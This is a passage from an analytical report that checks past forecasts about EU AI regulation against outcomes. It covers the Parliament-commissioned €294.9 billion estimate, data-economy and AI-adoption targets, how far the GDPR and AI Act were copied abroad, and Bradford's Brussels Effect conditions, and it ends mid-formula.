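Castro was right that Europe would trail, but the Center for Data Innovation had already ranked the EU third, behind the United States and China, in August 2019. A forecast of no change would also have been right. Castro's forecast would deserve more credit if the emphasis on ethics or the rules that followed had clearly made Europe's position worse, but the comparisons with Britain and other countries do not show that.

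| Claim | Who and when | Type of reasoning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe will be left behind in AI if it focuses on ethics | Castro, August 2019 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Europe made two of 95 notable models in 2025, but it already trailed in 2019 and no evidence ties the gap to ethics | Right in direction only |
| Strict AI rules will stifle Europe's investment and economic relevance | Razis, June 2021 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Investment rose, though far more slowly than in the United States; the high-risk duties have not started | Not yet due |
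| Without much more investment, Europe will lose its best AI researchers | European Commission, April 2018 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Investment rose, and eight EU countries together lost about 14 leading researchers in 2025 | Condition not met |
| The AI Act may make start-ups stop AI work or leave the EU | Surveyed founders, late 2022 | Reading of the legal text | About one in six were "considering" it, which fits any outcome | Cannot be scored |
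| The EU will invest €20 billion a year in AI during the 2020s | European Commission, 2018 | Official target stated as a forecast | The Commission did not define clearly what counted, and broad and narrow measures give different answers | Cannot be scored |

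## Did trust in regulated AI bring the promised growth and uptake?

Officials who rejected the warnings of decline forecast that people would trust ethical AI and therefore buy more of it. Andrus Ansip made the case in April 2019, when the Commission published a set of ethics guidelines. EUbusiness quotes him as saying, "It is only with trust that our society can fully benefit from technologies." Officials expected this trust to give Europe a competitive advantage. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) based that expectation on Europe's existing reputation for safe, high-quality products. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, made the same argument in *AI Ethic Guidelines published* and suggested a common brand, "Trustworthy AI made in Europe".

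Ansip was talking about voluntary guidelines. Fortune (2019) noted that there was no official talk yet of binding rules for companies, so it would be unfair to treat his remark as a forecast about the AI Act.

The argument also combines two claims, that trust raises the use of AI in Europe and that it helps European companies beat foreign ones. A law could increase use without giving European companies an advantage. If the AI Act makes supermarket chains more willing to buy hiring tools, American sellers gain as well as French ones. European companies would get an edge only if they adapted to the law sooner, or if buyers elsewhere preferred products from Europe.

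### How a study for Parliament reached €294.9 billion

Evas (2020) put figures on the trust argument in September 2020. *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, written for the European Parliament's research service, estimated that common EU action could add up to €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The consultancy Ecorys did the survey and modelling behind these figures.

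Ecorys's baseline was an economy in which the EU took no further action. Ecorys started with GDP and employment for 2019, applied the Commission's spring 2020 forecast for the next two years, and then assumed that both would grow until 2030 at their average rate since 2000. It also assumed that every sector would keep its 2019 share of the economy.

Ecorys then described two versions of an ethical framework. In the "uniform" version, an EU regulation imposes the same rules everywhere. In the "coordinated" version, a directive sets principles that each country turns into its own law. Both require AI to respect human autonomy, prevent harm and be fair, perhaps through human oversight, audits and certification. Ecorys did not specify who would have to do what and acknowledged that it had not tested specific measures.

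No data existed on what such a framework would do, so Ecorys asked experts. It approached 245 people in eight sectors, from farming to finance, and 43 agreed to take part. They needed to know about AI in their own industry, but they didn't need to know about AI ethics or policy. They estimated how demand, jobs, investment and other quantities would change within five years, with and without the framework. They chose from ranges, which Ecorys converted into single numbers. A "moderate" increase of 1–5% became 3%, and a "substantial" one of 5–10% became 7.5%. If half of a sector's experts chose "moderate" and half chose "unchanged", the estimated effect was 1.5%.

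Ecorys called the results on productivity and innovation unrealistic, so it asked again with smaller ranges, and 28 experts replied. The choices now ran from "roughly unchanged" to an increase of 0.5–1%. Ecorys had derived this scale from the experts' earlier consensus, but anyone who expected the rules to make firms less productive could not say so. Only two energy experts and one finance expert took part in this round.

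The answers entered the model in five places: demand for products, demand for labour, supply of labour, investment, and productivity. The model is a "computable general equilibrium" model, a system of equations for households, firms, government and trade that a computer solves together. Each sector's output, measured as value added, follows the formula

VA = σ(βL<sup>ν</sup> + (1 − β)K<sup>ν</sup>)<sup>1/ν</sup>

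where L is labour, K is capital, β and ν describe how the sector combines them, and σ is productivity. If the experts' answers implied a productivity gain of 0.4%, Ecorys raised σ by 0.4%, and the same workers and machines then produced 0.4% more. For demand, it adjusted the demand equation until sales rose by the experts' percentage with everything else held fixed, then let prices, wages and spending respond. The effects grew in equal steps from 2020 to 2025 and stayed at full size afterwards.

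By 2030, GDP was projected to be 1.4% above the baseline with the uniform framework and 1.9% above it with the coordinated one. Ecorys applied those percentages to its baseline to get gains of about €222 billion and €295 billion.

The model shows how a benefit would spread through the economy, but the benefit itself was an input supplied by experts. The model cannot test whether rules create trust, because none of its five inputs measures trust. Compliance costs were not a separate input either, so they counted only if experts had them in mind when answering. Some of the detailed results are hard to believe. Under the coordinated framework, modelled employment rose by 9.3% in construction but 0.7% in information and communication. The largest gain in value added, 3.3%, was in arts, entertainment and other services. Ecorys had no experts for that sector, so it averaged the effects for transport,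 health and finance, counting finance twice.

The famous figure is also for the coordinated version, whereas the AI Act, as a regulation, is closer to the uniform framework. The estimate for that framework is €221.8 billion and 3.3 million jobs. Ecorys attributed the coordinated version's larger gain to its flexibility, but elsewhere cited the same gain as evidence that "the stronger that regulatory framework, the clearer the benefits".

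Evas was more careful than the headline, calling the results initial and indicative and acknowledging that the sample was not representative. The abstract of the consultants' paper, which Pankowska (2020) lists among her publications in *Framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, omits much of that caution. According to the abstract, the study "demonstrates" that an ethical framework creates net economic benefits of up to €299 billion.

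The study included an earlier milestone of €182 billion to €244.5 billion within five years if the EU acted at once. But the AI Act entered into force almost four years after the study, and its main duties are due to apply in December 2027. If the benefits start then, they will have only three years to build up before the end of 2030. In the study, the third year of the uniform framework brings €82 billion.

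### The data economy in 2025

In a factsheet on the EU's data strategy, the European Commission (2020) forecast that the EU's data economy would grow from €301 billion in 2018 to €829 billion in 2025, or 5.8% of GDP. It also expected the EU to have 10.9 million data professionals by 2025, and 65% of the population to have basic digital skills.

Castilla-La Mancha's *Anexo C. Análisis del Informe sobre el Mercado Europeo de Datos 2024-2026* (2026), a Spanish regional government's summary of the Commission's latest data-market study, gives about €580 billion for 2024 and a projected €631 billion for 2025. The final 2025 figure may differ a little, but reaching the €829 billion forecast in 2020 would have required 43% growth in one year. Even the study's baseline scenario for 2030, €815 billion, is below that forecast. The number of data professionals also fell short, at a projected 8.6 million.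 The skills forecast came closer. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 40% of EU citizens lacked basic digital skills in 2025, so 60% had them.

The data economy more than doubled, but it grew by about 11% a year, not the 16% that the factsheet implied. Another European Commission page predicted only "over €550 billion" for the same year, and the data economy beat that forecast. *The European Data Market study 2024-2026* (European Commission, 2024) explains that the Commission's data-market studies usually publish three scenarios, so the factsheet's €829 billion may have been an optimistic one. A scorer still has to judge the Commission by the figure on its factsheet.

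All these totals are partly estimates. The market for data products and services was worth about €90 billion in 2024, and most of the remaining €490 billion is estimated effects on the rest of the economy. Researchers may also have changed how they calculate those effects since 2020, though probably not by enough to close a gap of almost €200 billion.

### The 75% target and the use of AI

In 2021 the Commission set a target for 75% of EU companies to use cloud computing, AI or big data by 2030. Some critics shortened this to 75% using AI, which is a much harder target. A bakery that keeps its accounts in an online service might count towards the Commission's target without using any AI.

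National figures show how much the wording matters. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 85% of Finnish firms used cloud services. Finland has therefore already passed 75% if every kind of cloud service counts, but it would miss the critics' version by 20 points. Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, reports in *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) that 18.5% of firms used AI in 2026 and 50.1% paid for cloud services.

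data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* draws on Eurostat's survey of firms with ten or more staff. In that survey, the share of firms using AI across the EU was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025.

Eurostat's 2026 edition still gives the 2025 figure, but some countries have published newer ones. In Germany the share of companies using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Finland's rose from 38% to 55% and Latvia's from 12.2% to 18.5%. Each is a relative increase of 40% to 55% on the year before. If the EU average grew at a similar rate, it would now be around 30%. At ten more points a year, it would reach about 70% in 2030, so even the critics' harder version might not be far off.

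Meeting the target would depend on small firms, because it counts a firm of 12 people and one of 12,000 equally. In Latvia, 62.9% of large firms used AI in 2026 but only 15.3% of small ones. Colajanni (2026) found in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* that small and medium-sized firms lagged in every country studied.

### Did trust cause the increase?

The timing suggests that it didn't. The share of firms using AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, although the GDPR was in force throughout and the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The share then rose by 12 points in the next two years, after chatbots had made AI cheap and easy to try. By 2025, about 10% of firms were using AI to generate images, video or audio, and 9% to generate text, speech or code. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were supposed to reassure buyers, had not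 yet started. News that a law was coming might have reassured some firms, but it doesn't explain why most of the increase came after 2023.

The public also started using AI without becoming especially comfortable with it. According to data.europa.eu, about a third of Europeans, and 64% of those aged 16 to 24, had used generative AI in the previous three months. In a separate survey, two-thirds of respondents agreed that AI and robots steal people's jobs, while more than 70% thought they made workplaces more productive. People may use AI because it is helpful, even if they worry about its effects on society.

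Firms' reasons for not using AI are better evidence on the trust argument. Markeviciute, in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports Eurostat's 2025 results for medium-sized and large firms:

| Reason for not using AI | Firms with 50–249 staff | Firms with 250 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Concern about data protection and privacy | 8.0% | 9.3% |
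| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Lack of suitable data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Ethical considerations | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Few firms gave ethics as a reason, which counts against the view that ethical doubts were the main obstacle. The two legal reasons are harder to interpret. Critics can say that EU rules created the legal uncertainty, while supporters can reply that clear rules would remove it and that the EU has been slow to provide them. A firm concerned about privacy may fear a fine, or it may not want its customers' records in another company's chatbot. None of the reasons covers firms that hold back because their customers distrust AI.

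Danish firms were the most likely to report a lack of expertise, at 15.4%, although Denmark is usually among the leaders in adopting AI. A high figure doesn't necessarily mean low use, because firms often discover what they lack only when they seriously consider using AI.

A newer Eurobarometer survey, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), also points to cost and skills as the main barriers. It found that 42% of small and mid-sized firms used AI or "algorithmic management", a broader category than Eurostat's that includes software for scheduling staff. Most of these firms described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% of firms fully automated decisions. Given this caution, the trust argument may still hold in part, because rules might matter much more to a firm deciding whether software should choose its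 employees than to one drafting emails with a chatbot.

The best test would be to offer buyers the same hiring tool with and without a certificate, then measure how many chose the certified version and what they would pay for it. Surveys showing support for regulation are a poor substitute. Evas cites a 2019 survey in which 51% of Europeans wanted public intervention to ensure ethical AI, but people can want regulation without being willing to pay more for regulated products. Sales can't yet show whether certification attracts buyers, because no hiring tool needs the AI Act's CE mark before December 2027.

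The last step of the argument, from use to growth, has better support. Colajanni found that greater use of AI between 2021 and 2025 went together with higher labour productivity, especially where firms used it for image recognition or to automate processes. The fixed-effects regression removes permanent differences between the groups being compared, such as Denmark having always been richer than Latvia. It does not rule out that firms doing well for other reasons had more money to spend on AI. Even if AI caused the gain, that would not show that regulation caused firms to use AI.

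### The verdicts

Two of these claims have a deadline of 2030, but only the one about how many firms use cloud computing, AI or big data can be scored then, because Eurostat can count those firms. The €294.9 billion estimate depends on a counterfactual, and comparing the outcome with Ecorys's baseline would mix the effect of the law with the effects of the pandemic, inflation and AI itself. The estimate was also only an upper limit, like Mueller's €400,000.

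| Claim | Who and when | Type of reasoning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical AI can become a competitive advantage for Europe | Ansip, April 2019 | Argument from precedent | "Can" fits any outcome, and Ansip named no measure or date | Cannot be scored |
| A common EU framework could add up to €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030 | Evas, September 2020 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Nobody can observe the economy without the framework | Cannot be scored |
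| If the EU acts now, it could gain €182 billion to €244.5 billion within five years | Evas, September 2020 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main duties have not started | Condition not met |
| The data economy will be worth €829 billion in 2025 | European Commission, 2020 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | It more than doubled from 2018, to a projected €631 billion | Right in direction only |
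| The EU will have 10.9 million data professionals in 2025 | European Commission, 2020 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | The number rose from 5.7 million to a projected 8.6 million | Right in direction only |
| 75% of firms will use cloud computing, AI or big data by 2030 | European Commission, 2021 | Official target stated as a forecast | 20% used AI alone in 2025, and cloud use is much higher where national figures exist | Not yet due |

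## Did other countries copy the EU's laws?

EU leaders hoped other governments would adopt the EU's strict rules, which would reduce the disadvantage to European companies. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) note that in 2019 both Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called for a GDPR for AI. The comparison implied a forecast that AI law would spread around the world as data protection law had. That forecast holds only if other countries did copy the GDPR and their reasons for doing so also apply to the AI Act.

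### How far data protection law spread

In October 2020 Bradford said that over 100 countries had data privacy rules modelled on the GDPR, according to Microsoft's *What is the Brussels Effect* (2020). That figure was too high. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar who tracks data privacy laws, counted 120 countries with one at the start of 2017, before the GDPR applied. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2021* put the number at 145 four years later and found that at least 13 other countries had updated or replaced older laws in 2019–20, almost always under the GDPR's influence. Even if all 25 new laws also followed the GDPR, the total would be 38 countries, or about 65 including EU members. Updates in 2017 and 2018 would add some, but probably not the 35 needed to reach 100.

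Much of Europe's influence on privacy law was decades old, and Bradford's number makes more sense if it includes countries that copied older European texts. These include the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive and the 1981 Convention 108 of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members. Mercer (2020) reported in *The Limitations of European Data Protection As A Model* that around 75 non-European countries had EU-style laws by 2018, but only a little over ten had adopted the principles new in the GDPR.

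In January 2020, Greenleaf and Cottier forecast in *2020 Ends a Decade of 62 New Data Privacy Laws* that over 200 countries would have data privacy laws by the end of the 2020s if the trend continued. At the end of 2019, 142 countries had such laws, and another 62 would bring the total to 204. The United Nations has only 193 members, so the forecast depends on self-governing territories, which Greenleaf and Cottier also count.

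The forecast may narrowly fail. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025) counted 172 by March 2025, with an average of 5.4 countries added each year since 2020. At that pace, the total would be about 198 at the end of 2029. Djibouti, The Gambia and Burundi have passed laws since that count, according to MyJoyOnline, but fewer countries are left to add. In 2023, Greenleaf found that only 18% of UN members had neither a law nor a bill, according to MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*.

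New laws appeared slightly faster in the 2010s, at 6.2 a year, than they have since, even though the GDPR applied for less than two years of that decade. Extending the old trend would have predicted the number of laws about as well as expecting the GDPR to inspire them. The GDPR's influence is clearer in the laws' content. Greenleaf (2022), in *Now 157 Countries*, found that the GDPR had substantially influenced most of the twelve laws passed in the previous year. By 2025 Greenleaf considered revisions of existing laws more important than new ones.

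One reason to copy the GDPR is to make it easier to receive personal data from the EU. Such data can flow freely to a country only if the Commission has issued an "adequacy decision", a finding that the country protects data about as well as the EU does. Otherwise companies need extra safeguards, such as special contracts. Japan received an adequacy decision after strengthening its law, and 12 countries had one by 2022. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, attributes the spread of European-style privacy laws partly to this wish to keep data flowing and partly to shared concerns about privacy. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) criticises the EU for using access to its market to impose rules on people who had no vote on them. ITIF adds that EU policymakers celebrate the spread of these rules as the voluntary adoption of EU values.

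### Counting people instead of countries

Gartner (2020), an American research company, forecast that "modern" privacy rules would cover 65% of the world's population by 2023, up from 10% in 2020. Gartner did not define "modern" in its press release, though it mentioned laws similar to the GDPR.

Gartner (2022) forecast in an update that privacy laws would cover 75% of the world's population by the end of 2024. A directory kept by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) allows a rough check. The IAPP's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs* put coverage at 6.3 billion people, or 79.3% of the population, in 2024, and concluded that the world had already passed Gartner's figure.

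That conclusion is too generous. IAPP counts any national data privacy law, old or new. Gartner must have used a much stricter test, because it put coverage at 10% in 2020, when about 145 countries had laws. IAPP must also have counted India as covered. Its figure leaves 1.6 billion people without a law, but India's 1.4 billion people and the populations of the United States, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which had no national law, add up to more than that. India passed its law only in August 2023 and did not issue the rules needed to bring it into force until November 2025. Without India, coverage falls to about 61%, which is below even the 65% forecast when any national law counts.

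*Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* (Simpson) reports that the directory's latest edition lists privacy laws in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, which have about 80% of the world's people. An earlier edition, from January 2025, listed 144 countries. The increase of 35 probably comes mostly from a longer list of territories, not from new laws passed in the year or so between editions.

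### China, India, Brazil and Britain

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 borrows the GDPR's protections against companies, but Siegmann and Anderljung note that it does not restrain the government's own use of data. A Chinese applicant could therefore have rights against the supermarket chain with the hiring tool but not against the police.

The forecasters were more clearly right about Brazil. Its general data protection law took effect in 2020, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) cites it as one of the notable laws that the GDPR inspired. India's similar law took much longer. India was already debating a new law when IAPP published its predictions for 2019.

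The United Kingdom should not count as a country that copied the GDPR, since it applied the regulation as an EU member and kept it after leaving. Parliament loosened some of the rules in 2025 but left the basic structure in place. This is evidence that a country may keep EU rules when it is free to drop them, which is a different claim from Bradford's.

### The federal privacy law that never came

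Many people expected the United States to pass a federal privacy law. IAPP's *2019 global legislative predictions* mentioned talks about one, and Mercer argued in January 2020 that Congress was likely to create a privacy regime, though not a European-style one. Mercer thought a patchwork of state laws, the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the GDPR's reach into American business would push lawmakers to act. But American law generally lets a company use personal data unless a rule forbids it, whereas EU law starts from the individual's right to control the data. Mercer also expected companies that praised the GDPR in public to lobby for something weaker.

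In December 2020 Bradford urged Washington to pass a federal law and noted that Microsoft, Facebook and Apple supported one (Columbia Business School's *Hey US Tech, Here Comes Brussels Effect*). Congress still has not passed one. Serious attempts failed in 2022 and 2024, and House Republicans have since introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would replace state laws with a national one, according to Privacy Analytics' *Data Privacy Frontline Report*.

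The states acted instead. By July 2026, 24 of them had passed comprehensive privacy laws, according to *International U.S. data privacy laws and regulations you need to know*. Mercer writes that the legal scholars Anupam Chander, Margot Kaminski and William McGeveran argued in a 2019 paper that American laws would be based on California's 2018 privacy act rather than the GDPR. They were right that the laws would have an American character, but most states followed Virginia's 2021 law rather than California's. Virginia had adapted a European-influenced bill that failed in Washington state. These laws use GDPR terms such as "controller" and "processor", but companies generally don't need a legal ground to use ordinary personal data, and people have to opt out of certain uses.

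### From the GDPR to the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager said the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". In its February 2020 digital strategy, the Commission had already noted that many countries had aligned their data protection laws with the EU's, and had proposed to repeat that success.

The precedent also appealed to some people concerned about long-term risks from advanced AI. In 2019 they were considering whether European policy was worth working on, given that Europe had few leading developers. One reason in favour was that other governments might adopt Europe's rules, which would matter most if the United States and China did so. They held this view tentatively and did not predict how often other governments would follow Europe.

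Greenleaf (2021), in *The ‘Brussels Effect’ of the EU’s ‘AI Act’ on Data Privacy*, called the proposal likely to become "a pivotal moment in the global regulation of artificial intelligence" and warned businesses outside Europe that they could have obligations under it. The warning was a sound reading of the proposal, and the adopted Act also covers some foreign companies that sell no AI systems in the EU, if their systems' output is used there. But applying an EU law to foreign companies is different from other countries copying that law. Greenleaf later distinguished this extraterritorial reach from other meanings of "Brussels Effect".

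Siegmann and Anderljung's report came out in August 2022, after the period covered here, but it is the most detailed forecast of how the 2021 proposal would influence other countries' laws. It describes four routes:

- governments copy the law because it is a ready-made blueprint;
- the EU gets its ideas into international standards and agreements;
- companies that already follow the EU rule lobby for it at home, so that local rivals face the same costs;
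- the EU rewards countries that adopt similar rules.

They expected the blueprint route to matter most. The prospect of an adequacy decision had done a lot to spread the GDPR, but the AI Act offers no similar reward. A Korean company that wants to sell the hiring tool in Europe must meet the AI Act whatever Korean law requires, and a matching Korean law would not by itself give it more access to the European market. This was the main weakness in using the GDPR to predict that other countries would copy the AI Act, and it was visible in the text of the 2021 proposal.

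They also warned that a similar law is not proof of copying, because two governments with the same problem may reach the same answer. Stronger evidence would be a traceable link from the EU's law to the later one, such as a lawmaker naming the EU's text as a source. The table uses that test.

| Place | Status | What matches the AI Act | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems; transparency | Resemblance |
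| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; still a draft in June 2026 | Excessive, high and lower risk levels | Documented |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Documented |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk levels; checks before high-risk systems are used | Resemblance |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Risk levels; bans on manipulation and social scoring | Resemblance |
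| Peru | Law of 2023, detailed rules of 2025 | Recruitment is high-risk; human oversight and record-keeping | Regional lawyers call the model European |
| Japan | In force since 2025 | Very little; no fines | None |
| Colorado | Original law of 2024, postponed from February to June 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems, including hiring tools | Resemblance |
| California | Law on the most advanced models in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans; incident reports | Resemblance |

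Borrowing from the EU is best documented in Brazil and Canada, though neither country had turned it into law. In Brazil, the lower house's lead lawmaker on an earlier bill called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for the bill's proposals, and the Senate commission that prepared the next bill planned to consider the EU's rules. Canada's government listed the EU proposal among the international norms its bill drew on, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

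South Korea's AI Basic Act uses language about risk and transparency similar to that of the EU's AI Act, but CEPA points out that it does not require developers to get an outside audit before launch. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, compared with up to 7% of worldwide turnover under the EU's act. The Korean maximum is less than the €29,277 that the Commission's contractors estimated it would cost to make a single system comply with the EU's rules.

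Of the American laws, Colorado's original one was the most similar to the EU's. Linklaters' *The Brussels Effect* describes its classification system as similar to the AI Act's, and the law covered decisions about jobs and loans. The similarity doesn't prove that Colorado copied the EU, since American lawmakers have their own reasons to worry about biased hiring software. California's law is closer to the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

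Other jurisdictions may also influence the EU. In 2018, almost three years before the Commission proposed a similar duty for chatbots, California passed a law requiring some bots to identify themselves as bots. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought "California Effect" would be a better name than "Brussels Effect" if such disclosure rules spread.

### Few followers or many?

CEPA concludes that the AI Act has inspired few other countries. It found that Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan were taking lighter approaches. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but it routinely adopts EU market rules as a member of the European Economic Area. CEPA wrote before Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed their laws, and it treated Canada's bill as pending when it had lapsed, so its list of countries following the EU needs the first two added and Canada removed.

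The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, published in June 2026, reaches a very different conclusion about Latin America. In it, Chilean lawyer José Luis Ambrosy describes the regional agenda as a risk-based framework "inspired by Europe, with a focus on fundamental rights". Peru's rules would treat the hiring tool as high-risk, and Chile's Congress is considering a bill with stronger duties for high-risk uses. The article also counts El Salvador's 2025 law, but that law is a poor example of European influence because it mainly promotes AI development.

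The two accounts are compatible because CEPA looks for governments that adopted strict, enforceable duties, while the International Bar Association includes drafts and general principles. CEPA says that Peru's laws echo the EU's, but reports warnings that the country lacks the oversight to enforce them. Building an authority that can inspect the software takes years, much longer than copying a list of high-risk uses.

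Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated much of this pattern. They thought the AI Act's influence might mainly reach countries with less geopolitical power, and that other governments would copy duties for high-risk systems more readily than the whole regulatory structure. No G7 country outside the EU has adopted a law like the Act. Other governments most readily copied duties such as human oversight and record-keeping, without the EU's system of standards and CE marks. Vietnam's checks on high-risk systems are a partial exception.

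They were less successful on China, which they considered more likely than the United States to borrow from the Act. They acknowledged that China had already started to regulate AI in its own way, with separate rules for recommendation systems and deepfakes. China has continued to add rules for particular technologies, and the closest match to the AI Act in either country came from Colorado. This doesn't disprove the forecast that China was "more likely" to borrow from the Act, but it doesn't support it either.

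Siegmann and Anderljung also traced the spread of the EU's earlier, voluntary ethics guidelines. New Zealand's AI principles cited the guidelines as a source, and Singapore's national strategy used EU wording. They cautioned that this influence might not lead to similar regulation, and it has not in either country.

CEPA gives three reasons why governments hesitated. The Act is hard to understand even for EU lawyers, the EU moved before international bodies had agreed on an approach, and companies have to pay for compliance before they can sell anything. The Digital Omnibus may have added a fourth, since a government that considered copying the high-risk rules in 2026 could see the EU postponing them.

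It may be too early to judge, though. Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and an average of 3.3 countries a year passed one over the next 52 years. The AI Act has been in force for a little over two years, so a handful of related laws is not obviously a slow start. CEPA also accepts that a major AI accident could make governments look for a ready-made text.

Crum thinks the Brussels Effect is the wrong description. He argues that nobody yet knows how best to regulate AI, so governments watch one another's experiments and copy selectively, and the EU learns from other countries as much as they learn from it. The AI Act is difficult to copy as a whole because standards bodies and codes of practice must still supply many of its details. Its prohibited practices are more specific and should be easier to copy. Kazakhstan's bans fit that prediction, but Korea's law does not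 because it lacks such bans.

Mutual learning describes Korea, Japan and California better than copying does. But Crum's theory is harder to prove wrong. It allows laws to become more alike if a policy works and to stay different if circumstances differ, so almost any mixture of laws would be consistent with it. Crum assessed the Act's likely influence from its design and did not measure how many countries had followed it. Bradford's account still works well for Peru and the Brazilian bill, where ideas seem to have moved mostly in one direction.

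### The search for a global agreement

The EU can also seek influence through treaties and joint declarations instead of persuading countries one by one to copy its laws. So far, the resulting commitments are voluntary. China and all EU members supported a statement on inclusive AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later, 87 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that included a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker*.

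In November 2026 the EU began another attempt to influence AI rules abroad. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels hoped for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, was pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argued that AI safety incidents often cross borders.

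Even if the talks succeed, an agreement about dangerous incidents at a few AI companies would have little in common with the AI Act's many duties for hiring tools and credit scores. It would be a success for European diplomacy but only weak evidence for the forecast that other countries would copy the Act.

### The verdicts

| Claim | Who and when | Type of reasoning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
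| Other countries follow the EU on data privacy, and over 100 have rules modelled on the GDPR | Bradford, October 2020 | Argument from precedent | Most new laws followed the GDPR, but the figure was too high | Right in direction only |
| Over 200 countries will have data privacy laws by the end of the 2020s | Greenleaf and Cottier, January 2020 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | 172 did by March 2025, a pace that leads to about 198 | Not yet due |
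| Modern privacy rules will cover 65% of people by 2023 | Gartner, September 2020 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Coverage rose, but only to about 61% without India, whose law was not in force | Right in direction only |
| The United States will probably get a federal privacy law, unlike the GDPR | Mercer, January 2020 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Congress has not passed one | Wrong |
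| California's privacy law, not the GDPR, will be the basis for American laws | Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2019 | Argument from precedent | 24 states passed laws, but most followed Virginia | Right in direction only |
| Europe might set an example on AI that others adopt | People concerned about long-term AI risk, 2019 | Argument from precedent | "Might" fits any outcome | Cannot be scored |
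| The EU is leading the development of global AI norms | European Commission, April 2021 | Argument from precedent | Several countries passed related laws, mostly lighter ones, and few show documented borrowing | Right in direction only |
| The AI Act is likely to be a pivotal moment in global AI regulation | Greenleaf, June 2021 | Argument from precedent | No observable fact would settle what counts as pivotal | Cannot be scored |
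| The AI Act may bind businesses outside Europe | Greenleaf, June 2021 | Reading of the legal text | It does, and duties for foreign developers of general-purpose models started in August 2025 | Right |
| Some other countries will adopt EU-inspired AI rules | Siegmann and Anderljung, August 2022 | Argument from precedent | Peru did, though "some" set a low bar | Right |

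## Did companies apply EU rules worldwide or keep products out of Europe?

EU rules can also spread without action by foreign lawmakers. In spring 2018, Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies to meet the GDPR and applied the new versions to Americans too, although no American law required it. This is the *de facto* Brussels Effect that Bradford described. Others expected companies to keep products out of Europe rather than adapt them.

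### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects companies to follow one government's rules everywhere if that government has a large market, the capacity to regulate and strict rules, if the consumers it protects cannot move elsewhere, and if the product is costly to split by region. These conditions do not all fit AI models sold over the internet equally well.

- Market size: the EU has about 450 million consumers and, by Siegmann and Anderljung's estimate in 2022, at least 15% of the world's AI market. Once a company has trained a model for Americans, selling it to Europeans costs little extra, so most developers have good reason to stay. A developer that gives its model away has less to lose by excluding Europe.
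- Regulatory capacity: a government needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The EU's maximum fines are large, but the AI Office could not fine model providers until August 2026.
- Strict rules: the EU has to demand more than other governments in at least some respects. It does so compared with the United States, which has no general federal AI law, but China regulated recommendation systems earlier and in some ways more strictly.
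- Consumers who cannot move: a bank can escape a tax on trading by moving its trades to another city, but a chatbot's European users stay in Europe, so moving the head office to Texas would not help its developer. The developer can still delay the product.
- Products that are costly to split: training a second model for Europe would be very expensive. Showing a label or a consent notice only to Europeans is cheap, because a website can estimate visitors' locations from their internet addresses.

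The cost of making a separate EU version therefore varies from one duty to another, even for the same chatbot. Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive kind of split "early forking", in which a developer has to change something fundamental at the start and then maintain two systems.

They also turned the decision into a comparison of profits. A company that has already built an EU version will sell it elsewhere if

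R<sub>EU</sub> − C<sub>EU</sub> > R<sub>other</sub> − C<sub>other</sub> − F − D

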